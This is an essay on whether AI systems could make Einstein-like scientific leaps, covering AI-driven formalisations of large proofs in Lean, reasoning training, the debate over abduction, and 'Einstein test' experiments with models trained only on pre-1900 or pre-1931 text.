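Formalising a known proof is a cleaner comparison than solving a new problem, because somebody has already had the ideas and what remains is mostly labour. There is a lot of it, because human mathematicians skip steps that other mathematicians can fill in, and a Lean proof has to include them all.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a lot of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise a proof. For the first five years, he planned only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude formalised the whole proof in 11 days.

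The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics humans wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes told the agents what to do first. But the agents relied on earlier human work, building on Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one.

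Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days, and Buzzard's five-year goal was smaller than what the agents achieved. But he and his collaborators had other jobs, and they were trying to write code that other people could reuse. Most of the agents' code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The agents also worked much faster than they had estimated. On the fifth morning they planned "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major step, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and they finished it that night.

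The second case is larger. Groups describe symmetry, and mathematicians can build all other finite groups from the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved the complete list of finite simple groups in more than 500 articles and some 15,000 pages, though Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the total nearer 10,000 pages. A few specialists have spent decades rewriting the proof in a shorter form, and were still partway through in 2015, according to Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

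Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the theorem's original proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Humans contributed more than they did to the Fermat proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and Axiom gave the agents a blueprint of the argument at the start. The work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems, which the formal proof avoids by taking a different route.

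No human team had tried to formalise the entire classification, but one had formalised part of it, Walter Feit and John Thompson's odd order theorem from 1963, whose proof is 255 pages long. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years to formalise it in a proof-checking program, finishing in 2012. At that rate, the full 15,000 pages would take about 350 years, more than five thousand times as long as Axiom took. I would not put much weight on that ratio, since Gonthier's team spent much of its time building basic tools that nobody has to build again, and a larger team could have worked faster.

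Humans have done so little of this work partly because formal proofs are long. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) introduces the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Axiom's agents wrote nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for every page of the classification. If a journal page has about 45 lines, the factor is around 64, although human experts would probably have written a shorter formal proof. Axiom has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, turning 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

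### A thousand copies

The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, or 6,300 a second, which is nearly twice the rate of Aaronson's Einstein. One person would have to talk for 57 years without stopping to say as much. No single agent wrote nearly that fast. Claude Fable 5.1, a model of similar ability, produces about 60 tokens a second, so the total corresponds to roughly a hundred copies writing continuously. At the price Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1, the output alone would cost about $300,000.

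Copies worked well here because the proof splits into thousands of separate statements. Anthropic's first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, helped build (DAPLab, 2026). It keeps all the statements in one shared tree, so an agent can see which ones still need a proof and which proofs depend on them. Lean checks each proof as it arrives, so the agents do not have to trust one another's work.

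Extra copies don't help, however, when an argument needs a million tokens written in order. One copy of Opus 5.5 would take about three hours, and so would a thousand copies, because the other 999 couldn't start until the first had finished. A mind writing 3,300 tokens a second would take five minutes. The copies could instead try a thousand different arguments at once, which is useful if somebody can tell which one is right. But they all come from the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots.

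Still, copies let AI pursue many lines of thought at once, which people can't do. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why a human brain can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits a second. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's tests the model could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, helpers that each do part of a job.

Providers can also make one copy faster by running fewer copies at once. A chip works most efficiently when it handles many requests together, because it can then read the model's numbers from memory once for all of them. But each request moves more slowly. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reports that a single user of the model Qwen 3.5 397B gets 163 tokens a second. With 256 requests in progress at once, the system completes 7.33 requests a second, so each takes about 35 seconds.

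Users who want more serial speed therefore pay more for each token. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price when it was introduced in February 2026 (Willison, 2026). For Fable 5.2, fast mode costs twice the normal price, at $80 per million output tokens instead of $40, for the same speed-up of up to 2.5 times. Anthropic recommends it for interactive work, where a person is waiting for each reply, and the standard speed for long autonomous tasks. So its customers have little reason to pay for serial speed on the kind of work a fast Einstein would do.

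## Do language models reason as Einstein did?

A sped-up Einstein needs Einstein's quality of thought as well as speed. Pinker thought AI was not acquiring that quality, because Einstein visualised scenes and manipulated equations, whereas a network absorbs patterns. Historians can check the claim about Einstein closely because many of his notebooks and letters survive. Pinker's account of AI needs updating because developers have changed how they train models since 2022.

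### From a falling man to the field equations

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on special relativity. Einstein checked whether each branch of physics fitted the new theory. Electromagnetism already did and mechanics needed some changes, but gravity was a problem, because in Newton's theory it acts instantly over any distance. He thought of the falling man while working on the article.

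Einstein's idea rested on the fact, known to every physicist, that all bodies fall alike under gravity. In Newton's theory, this happens only if a body's inertial mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate, equals its gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton had checked this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later checked it to a few parts in a billion, but nobody could explain why the two were equal. Einstein proposed that a room at rest in a gravitational field is equivalent to a room accelerating through empty space. In the accelerating room, dropped objects stay level with each other because nothing pulls on them and the floor accelerates toward them.

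The principle predicts that gravity bends light. If a room accelerates upward, its floor rises a little while a beam of light crosses it, so the beam seems to bend down, and gravity must have the same effect. Light takes 10⁻⁸ seconds to cross a room three metres wide. At the Earth's surface, it would drop by ½ × 9.8 m/s² × (10⁻⁸ s)² in that time, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, roughly a third of the width of a proton. That is too small to measure, so Einstein needed the sun for a test.

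By 1912 he had also thought about a spinning disc. According to special relativity, measuring rods along the moving rim shrink but rods along the radius do not, so the circumference is no longer π times the diameter. Einstein concluded that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces to describe gravity. He didn't know this mathematics, so he asked for help from an old classmate, Marcel Grossmann, who had become a professor of mathematics in Zurich.

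Einstein's notebook from the winter of 1912–13 contains equations very close to the final ones of general relativity. He and Grossmann rejected them, partly because they mistakenly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and steady. Einstein had wrongly assumed that space stays flat in such a field, an assumption that had also halved his 1911 prediction for the bending of starlight. In 1913 the two men published a substitute, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out what it implied for Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. They calculated 18 arcseconds, but Einstein kept the theory.

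By the autumn of 1915 he had also found that the theory could not handle rotation and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed. He returned to the ideas in the notebook, and in November he sent the Prussian Academy one paper a week for four weeks. On the 18th he announced that he could account for the full 43 arcseconds. On the 25th he presented the finished equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

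The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant. The line is shorthand for ten equations.

The historian John Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*, calls this route "more indirect, more inspired, more tortured and more fallible" than the one he teaches his students. His *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* stresses that Einstein was also guided by the requirement that energy and momentum be conserved, which is less famous than his thought experiment of the falling man. Einstein and Grossmann used this requirement to derive their equations in 1913, and it is still the fastest way to derive the 1915 equations.

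Pinker's description of Einstein is right but simplified. Einstein pictured scenes mostly in the early years, then spent years working on equations, with a lot of help and several mistakes. We also know about these pictures largely from his own later accounts. He described the falling man around 1920, and he used the sealed elevator to explain the idea afterwards, as Western News notes.

Very little evidence pushed Einstein toward a new theory of gravity. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times a century, so the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century are one part in 12.5 million of its motion. But at the end of 1907 he told a friend, Conrad Habicht, that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly.

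### Practice with an answer key

Pinker's phrase about soaking up patterns still fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning training then works roughly as follows. Suppose the model attempts the same problem sixteen times, and a program checks the final answers and finds four right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those margins. Then it moves on to the next problem.

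The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn this way without worked solutions to copy. It rewarded its model R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. During training, the model's score on a hard American school math competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its earlier steps.

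Pinker was right that somebody has to supply problems with known answers. But models no longer have to imitate human solutions, because they can find their own by trial and error. This training has them do a great deal of line-by-line manipulation of equations, which is half of what Pinker said Einstein did. They are much weaker at the other half, visualizing physical scenes. Models can look at images and write programs that simulate a scene, but they do most of their reasoning in words and symbols. Einstein said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking.

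The more serious limit is that training relies on an answer key, and nobody in 1907 could have graded the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. A trained model can still attempt questions that have no known answer, just as physicists do research after years of exercises with solutions at the back of the book. People disagree about whether a model could produce an idea like Einstein's.

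### Zahavy's case that models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the company's mathematics system AlphaProof, argued in January that it could not. Zahavy's *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), a position paper, begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. At the bottom is a line for the experiences of our senses, E. A curved arrow leaps from it to a system of axioms, A, from which Einstein deduces particular statements and checks them against E. No chain of logic leads from E to A, and Zahavy calls the leap the jump. (He had an AI redraw the diagram, and it garbled the symbols for the axioms.)

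Zahavy classifies this step using three forms of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans.

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
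- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a result to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science needs. He uses "abduction" for two different kinds of reasoning. One is picking a likely cause from those already known, as a mechanic or a doctor does, or as someone does who guesses that the beans came from the bag. The other is inventing a new rule, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Much of the argument that followed his paper is hard to settle because "abduction" can mean either.

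Zahavy then disputes a popular theory in AI research, associated with Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is data compression. In this theory, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy objects that Newton's theory already reproduced them almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. If it did notice the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the easy fix was to add an unseen planet, which astronomers had tried. A theory of curved spacetime looks simple only once somebody has it, and Einstein worked through many ugly equations to reach his.

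There is some experimental support for this. Alvin Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits very accurately but had formed no representation of gravity, only a patchwork of regularities that happened to give the right paths. But that model was trained only on orbits. A language model learns from text, and by 1907 anyone who read physics could have seen that Newton's gravity and special relativity contradict each other. That contradiction motivated Einstein far more than any measurement did.

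Zahavy concedes this. He thinks a modern AI could plausibly find the contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, and that proposing a field theory of gravity on the model of Maxwell's theory is close to deduction. He also thinks a language model given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even catch the error about static fields by dropping one assumption at a time. These steps would cover the last three of Einstein's eight years of work, which contained the hardest mathematics. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein had gathered by 1913, but several of those need no jump either. One came from Max von Laue and another from Newton, and Einstein deduced a third, that the energy of gravity is itself a source of gravity.

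The equivalence principle is most of what remains. Zahavy thinks Einstein found it by simulating being inside a falling or accelerating room, where the imagined sensation matched the feeling of weight he remembered. Language models use the word "falling" but have never experienced it. Zahavy therefore recommends world models, AI systems that generate an environment in which an agent can act. He does not think a video generator is enough, since it only reproduces the fact that apples usually fall in videos. He thinks the AI must be able to intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable, and see what happens.

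This probably would not help where Zahavy needs it to. A simulator based only on Newton's laws would correctly show everything in the elevator floating together once the cable was cut. Physicists had known that for two centuries, and all of them had felt gravity in their own bodies. Einstein saw the same fact as a clue, and a better simulation of falling does not explain how he did so. Zahavy seems to recognize the difficulty, because he adds that such systems may need strong beliefs about how the world ought to be structured.

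### Routes that need no elevator

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, accept that language models cannot jump but think that Zahavy has the wrong reason. They point to Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. Planck needed no bodily intuition for that. In their telling, he acted because classical physics implied that a hot body radiates infinite energy, and he could not accept that.

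They conclude from this that a system can invent a new axiom only if it loses something physical when it is wrong, and loses more the larger the error. They argue that a language model with fixed numbers does not meet this condition, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to produce than a right one. They prove that the model's uncertainty about its next token depends only on its fixed numbers, one sampling setting and the text so far, so it cannot depend on whether the answer is true.

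Balani and Panda rely on measurements by Ahmed Gamal Eldin rather than experiments of their own. He gave three models from Meta's older Llama family questions that ranged from recalling known results to reasoning far outside anything familiar. The largest model got 100% of the easiest questions right and 17% of the hardest, but its measured uncertainty differed by only 0.011 units between the two sets. This is good evidence that those models did not detect when a question was too hard for them. The measurements don't test whether a model can invent an axiom, and the models had no reasoning training.

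The proof establishes less than it seems to. A brain's next state also depends only on its present state and its inputs. Models with reasoning training do use more energy when they detect an error, because they write more tokens after a failed attempt. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match between the effort of models and of people on problems of this kind. Undetected errors don't make a model use extra energy, but that was true of Planck as well.

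The history is also shaky, because Planck was responding to new measurements and not to an infinity. In October 1900 colleagues in Berlin told him about results that contradicted the radiation formula he had been defending. He quickly found a formula that fitted, then spent two months looking for a reason why it should hold. Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" for the infinity only in 1911. Because Planck had new data to fit, his case weakens the theory about cost. He remains a good counterexample to Zahavy, since he reached the quantum by counting ways to distribute energy and not by imagining any sensation.

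General relativity can be derived in more than one way. Balani and Panda mention a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who pointed to a derivation that Richard Feynman worked out long after Einstein. It starts from special relativity and quantum theory, in which particles carry forces. A force that reaches across the universe, attracts everything and also acts on light needs a massless particle with a particular spin. This particle carries energy, so gravity must act on it too, and the only consistent way to allow for this leads to Einstein's equations. The derivation does not use Einstein's thought experiment of a falling man. But Feynman already knew the result he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

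The mathematician David Hilbert, working from a few axioms, arrived at nearly the same equations for general relativity as Einstein at nearly the same time. *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf* quotes the physicist Kip Thorne's contrast between Hilbert's elegant mathematics and Einstein's arduous trial and error as an overly dramatic account. The paper credits Einstein's mistaken theory of 1913 with preparing the ground for general relativity. Hilbert had also heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915, and he started from Einstein's idea of what gravity was.

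These examples matter because Zahavy's title makes a claim about what models cannot do, while most of his argument is about how Einstein reached his equations. A system that never pictures anything may still reach them another way. But neither Feynman nor Hilbert discovered the equivalence principle independently, so the examples do not show that a machine could have reached the equations without Einstein's work.

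### One suggested jump and two tests

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a case where a model may have made a small jump. In July 2026 a person showed Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting shift in distances that a passing wave leaves behind, and asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and see whether their sources could improve the work. Claude noticed that the figure drew its field as short line segments with identical ends, which cosmologists also use to show how mass distorts our view of distant galaxies behind it. It proposed that the two fields use the same mathematics. In both, going from the source to the pattern of lines and back multiplies each component by (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2), apart from a constant, where ℓ measures how finely that component varies across the sky.

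Farmer acknowledges that a human supplied the search strategy, that the first checks took place in the same session that produced the idea, and that somebody may have published the connection before. A physicist who had worked in both fields would probably see it quickly. But Zahavy claims that models are incapable of abduction in principle, so one example is enough to refute that claim, if it counts as abduction. Farmer thinks it does, because Claude recognised two apparently different structures as one. Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein did something similar when he treated inertial and gravitational mass as the same.

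Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested the narrower question of whether a model can drop its natural answer when the facts rule it out. Their simplest puzzle has a known starting point, a known end point and a hidden set between them. Given only this, a model usually fills the hidden set with a single element. The puzzle then adds that the set has at most three elements and that some operation rearranges them. Doing the operation twice restores the original arrangement, and it moves at least one element but not the one reached from the starting point. The only structure that fits has one element that stays put and two that trade places.

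Of the fourteen models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 159 of 162 such problems. In 13,300 answers, the fourteen models gave the natural answer that the problem had excluded only once. Writing out the reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 32B, which does this, got 97% of the basic problems right, while the older Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than twice as large but answers at once, got none.

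The result shows that a language model can do more than repeat the likeliest continuation. It shows much less about whether models can reason as Einstein did, because Shi and colleagues supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer. Their checking program solves the small puzzles in about two seconds by trying every possibility. They say it remains untested whether a model can propose the constraints and the kind of object that might satisfy them.

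Models do worse when the evidence arrives gradually. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) had models name the hacking group behind an attack, giving them a few more clues at each turn. The models rarely changed their first guess. The test ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and half of the eight models were small enough to run locally, so the strongest current systems may well do better. Einstein was also slow to change his mind, keeping the *Entwurf* theory for more than two years although it wrongly predicted Mercury's orbit.

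### Obedient students

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, recalls that he got top marks all his life but turned out to be a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI is heading the same way. Amodei had predicted a data centre full of geniuses, but Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers".

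Wolf argues that AI developers measure progress with exams, which reward answers that somebody already knows. In his view, a scientific revolution starts with a person who asks whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did "despite all his training dataset". He considers even move 37, a startling move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, an excellent answer to a question set by the rules. He would be more impressed by a machine that invented Go. He predicted that AI would soon find beautiful mathematical proofs, but said these wouldn't count. In June 2025 he repeated to Fortune (2025) that current systems were unlikely to make major scientific discoveries.

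Einstein only partly fits the contrast between good students and rebels. Wolf mentions that Einstein failed the entrance exam for the Swiss polytechnic in Zurich, but he was sixteen, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did very well in mathematics and physics. He was stubborn but also thoroughly trained. Wolf's complaint is about how models are trained, since companies reward them for being agreeable and could reward them for something else. It would be easy to train a model to contradict textbooks, but hard to reward it for being right when it does, because finding out whether it was right may take decades.

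Djajadikerta discusses that difficulty. Hendrik Lorentz's theory kept the ether, the medium light was thought to travel through, and Einstein's discarded it, but at first both explained the known experiments about equally well. A system that scored new ideas by their agreement with established science would have ranked Lorentz's theory higher. Simplicity is a better guide but still an unreliable one, since J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom was simple but wrong.

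He also warns that AI inherits the concepts in its data. William Farr, a Victorian physician, found that deaths from cholera in London fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air collecting in low places. A machine trained on Farr's tables would have predicted the next outbreak well but would not have proposed a germ in the water, because nobody had recorded one. The example works against a model trained only on tables, but does not apply as easily to one trained on text of every kind. In 1849, the year of the epidemic Farr was studying, John Snow published his argument that cholera spreads through water. Farr accepted this in the 1860s.

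### Fixed weights and borrowed meanings

Some critics object to the architecture itself. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so conversations don't permanently change it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued that a system that cannot learn on the job is a dead end. Balani and Panda want hardware that keeps adjusting the weights as it runs. The objection is especially serious for a sped-up Einstein, who is supposed to gain a thousand years of experience in one year. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would fill that space in five minutes at Aaronson's speed.

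The best answer is that models can write things down. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days from a shared record of what they had proved and what remained to be proved. Einstein relied on paper too, and in 1915 he returned to ideas he had written in a notebook three years earlier. But by then he had also learned enough to see why he had been wrong to reject them. A model rereading its notes is more like a capable new colleague, who has the record of the work but didn't learn from doing it.

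A model can also learn in a lasting way after its main training has ended, by changing its weights. When AlphaProof faced a hard problem, it generated variations of it and trained on them before returning to the original. This takes a lot of computation, and it works because Lean can check each attempted proof.

Zahavy is not the only one to claim that models lack grounding in the physical world, and he cites the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li in support. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues hold an unusual version of this view. They argue that models use symbols humans have already connected to the world, and that models only appear to perform abduction because they assemble their output from explanations people wrote. A reasonable reply is that Einstein also inherited most of his concepts. His happiest thought, for example, depended on the law of falling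 bodies, which he had read about, as a model has.

Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's idea is new or borrowed. Mossel (2026), a mathematician at MIT, argues that claims about models deriving new science cannot be refuted, and so are not properly scientific, as long as outsiders cannot search the training data. Sceptics' claims are also hard to refute, because anyone can dismiss a good hypothesis as an echo of something the model may have read. For relativity, researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on text written before Einstein's papers.

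## Can a model taught only older physics rediscover relativity?

Aaronson imagined giving his AI the physics of 1904 and watching it find special relativity within hours. The Einstein test is a version of this experiment, without the time limit, that people can run on real systems. They train a model only on text written before a great discovery, pose the problem that led to the discovery, and see whether the model solves it.

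Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) set out rules for such a test in *The Einstein Test*. They wanted a sign of superintelligence that people could look for without first agreeing on what intelligence is, so they proposed using great past insights as test questions with known answers. They excluded discoveries that came from luck, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search, such as, in their view, the periodic table. They preferred physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether two differently worded theories are equivalent.

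Under their rules, developers submit a design and a training procedure before they know which discovery the examiners will choose. The system then learns from everything people knew before that discovery. The examiners give it the questions that troubled the discoverer, without suggesting that an answer exists. The system may give up or ask for experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people of the time could have run those experiments at a reasonable cost. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or includes it.

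Avoiding hints is harder than this suggests. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a prediction of the 1905 theory, and physicists didn't measure it until 1938, so a question that mentions it gives away part of the answer. The same three researchers kept the example in a revised proposal, published in May 2026 with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, which presents the test as a measure of transformative science instead of superintelligence.

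### What a physicist could read in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described a simpler version on 17 February 2026. According to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of "say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which he considered a true test of AGI. He thought the systems available then would clearly fail and that one able to pass was still a few years away. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports the same proposal from that week's AI summit in New Delhi.

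The choice of cutoff year makes a large difference. A model that had read everything up to 1911 would know Einstein's 1907 article on the equivalence principle, his first prediction about starlight, and Hermann Minkowski's 1908 version of special relativity, which treats space and time as a single four-dimensional geometry. Zahavy argued that language models cannot make the jump to the equivalence principle, but this model would already know the principle. It would face only the later part of Einstein's work, much of which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. To test the jump, the examiners would need a cutoff before November 1907.

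Elon Musk objected that Hassabis had set the bar for AGI too high, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the debate. Musk argued that Einstein was the great exception among humans, so a machine that matched him would be a superintelligence. A columnist had a similar worry in El País's *El test de Einstein* (2026). Perhaps half a dozen people could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess when IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, and the columnist wondered what such standards mean for the rest of us.

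Musk is right if AGI means matching a typical person. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein and did not find general relativity. But Hassabis explained that his AGI would have to do everything humans can do with the brain's architecture, and Einstein had a human brain. By that definition, it is fair to require AGI to pass the test, though passing would not be enough. A system might derive the field equations and still be bad at long-term planning or continual learning, two abilities that Hassabis listed as missing from current systems. A sped-up Einstein would have to pass the test however we define AGI.

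### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried the test with an even earlier cutoff. He trained his language model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text written before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens of text. Hla then trained the model further, first on physics texts and then on examples of how to answer physics questions. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, giving the model observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain and rewarding it for reasoning about why the old physics fails. One such observation was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own set of such contradictions, and the eleventh version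 did best.

The score measures something much easier than the Einstein test, because a person has already picked out the observations that matter. The rewards can also push the model toward the modern answer, even if its training text stops in 1899, because anyone who decides today which reasoning about the photoelectric effect to reward already knows that answer.

According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a feature in *Nature*, the model once answered a question about the photoelectric effect by saying that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's packets of energy. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment, but the article mentions no comparable success with gravity. The model mostly failed, writing plausible physics in the style of the period without grasping how the phenomena were related.

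Even the good answer may have repeated something the model had read. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and a model trained on the physics of the 1890s could easily have picked up the phrase. Einstein's packets differ from Stokes's pulses because each packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. This can be tested, since it means dim violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. An answer that included this relation would have been much more impressive.

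Machina Mirabilis is also very small. It can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, whereas Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity fills 31 journal pages. Even if the model had found the right starting point, it could not have processed the whole argument at once.

### Too few old books

A bigger model would be easy to build, but there may not be enough old text to train it properly. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by trial and error, starting from V3, a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Talkie, the largest historical model with a published account in spring 2026, was trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

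| Model | Latest text | Training text (tokens) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1899 | 22 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 671 billion |

V3 had read about 57 times as much as Talkie and 670 times as much as Machina Mirabilis.

Hassabis's test wouldn't work on Talkie, because newspapers had explained relativity many times by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest asking such a model for later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's helicopter or the photocopier. So far they have shown their historical models a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if one attempt in a hundred worked. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie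 was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That takes some idea of what it means to undo an operation, which is impressive for a model that has never read about a digital computer, but it falls far short of deriving Einstein's field equations.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing the questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and in handling numbers. The researchers partly blame bad scans. No text from 1930 was originally digital, so software has to read it from images of the pages, and Talkie's version of *The Wonderful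 Wizard of Oz* is full of garbled words. In their experiments, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

They estimated that they could grow their collection to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But nobody thought the original ChatGPT could have discovered general relativity, and a trillion tokens is less than a tenth of V3's training data. A model for Hassabis's test would also have to leave out text from the two decades up to 1930. It would need German text too, because Einstein, Planck and Minkowski published mostly in German and Talkie's text is nearly all English.

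Benrimoh and colleagues don't think the shortage of old text fully excuses a machine's failure, because humans become intelligent on far less reading and perhaps the right design would too. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 440 million words in ten years, less than 3% of what Machina Mirabilis learned from. Einstein had also spent his life seeing, touching and moving things, experience that isn't in any library, and they would allow an AI simulated senses to make up for that. So the shortage is specifically a problem for language models as people build them now.

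### Leaks from the future

Adding more text also makes it more likely that later knowledge gets in. Talkie's text should end on 31 December 1930, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws got into an earlier, smaller version. Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany got into the full version. Levine and colleagues' filter for anachronisms missed these. Some documents have the wrong date in the catalogue, and others are old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. Newer scanning software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

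Researchers have begun to measure how much later information leaks into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a set of 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from before its cutoff, it has learned some history, and if it recalls one from afterwards, later information has leaked. The researchers also measure the probability a model assigns to the description of each event together with its year. For historical models, this probability starts to fall shortly before the cutoff and stays lower after it.

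*Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports the same gradual rise for a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840, and explains why it starts early. Much of what is known about a year comes from books written later. The court chronicles that dominate the model's training text for the period stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. Physics textbooks also take years to absorb new results, so the training text for a model with a 1911 cutoff would cover the physics of 1890 well and that of 1910 only thinly. Einstein's contemporaries learned the latest results from letters, lectures and conversation.

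Asking a model about historical events after its cutoff date will probably reveal whether its training data included later newspapers. This check is much less useful for a test of relativity, where a single sentence could spoil the result. An 1890s mechanics textbook reissued in 1925 might have a new preface mentioning that gravity is the curvature of space and time. A model could learn this from the preface and still know nothing about the First World War, so questions about the war would not reveal the leak.

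Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be far cheaper, but according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. A modern model asked to play a physicist of 1911 might never mention curved spacetime, but it would still have learned from later physics that the small drift in Mercury's orbit deserves attention and that a missing planet does not explain it.

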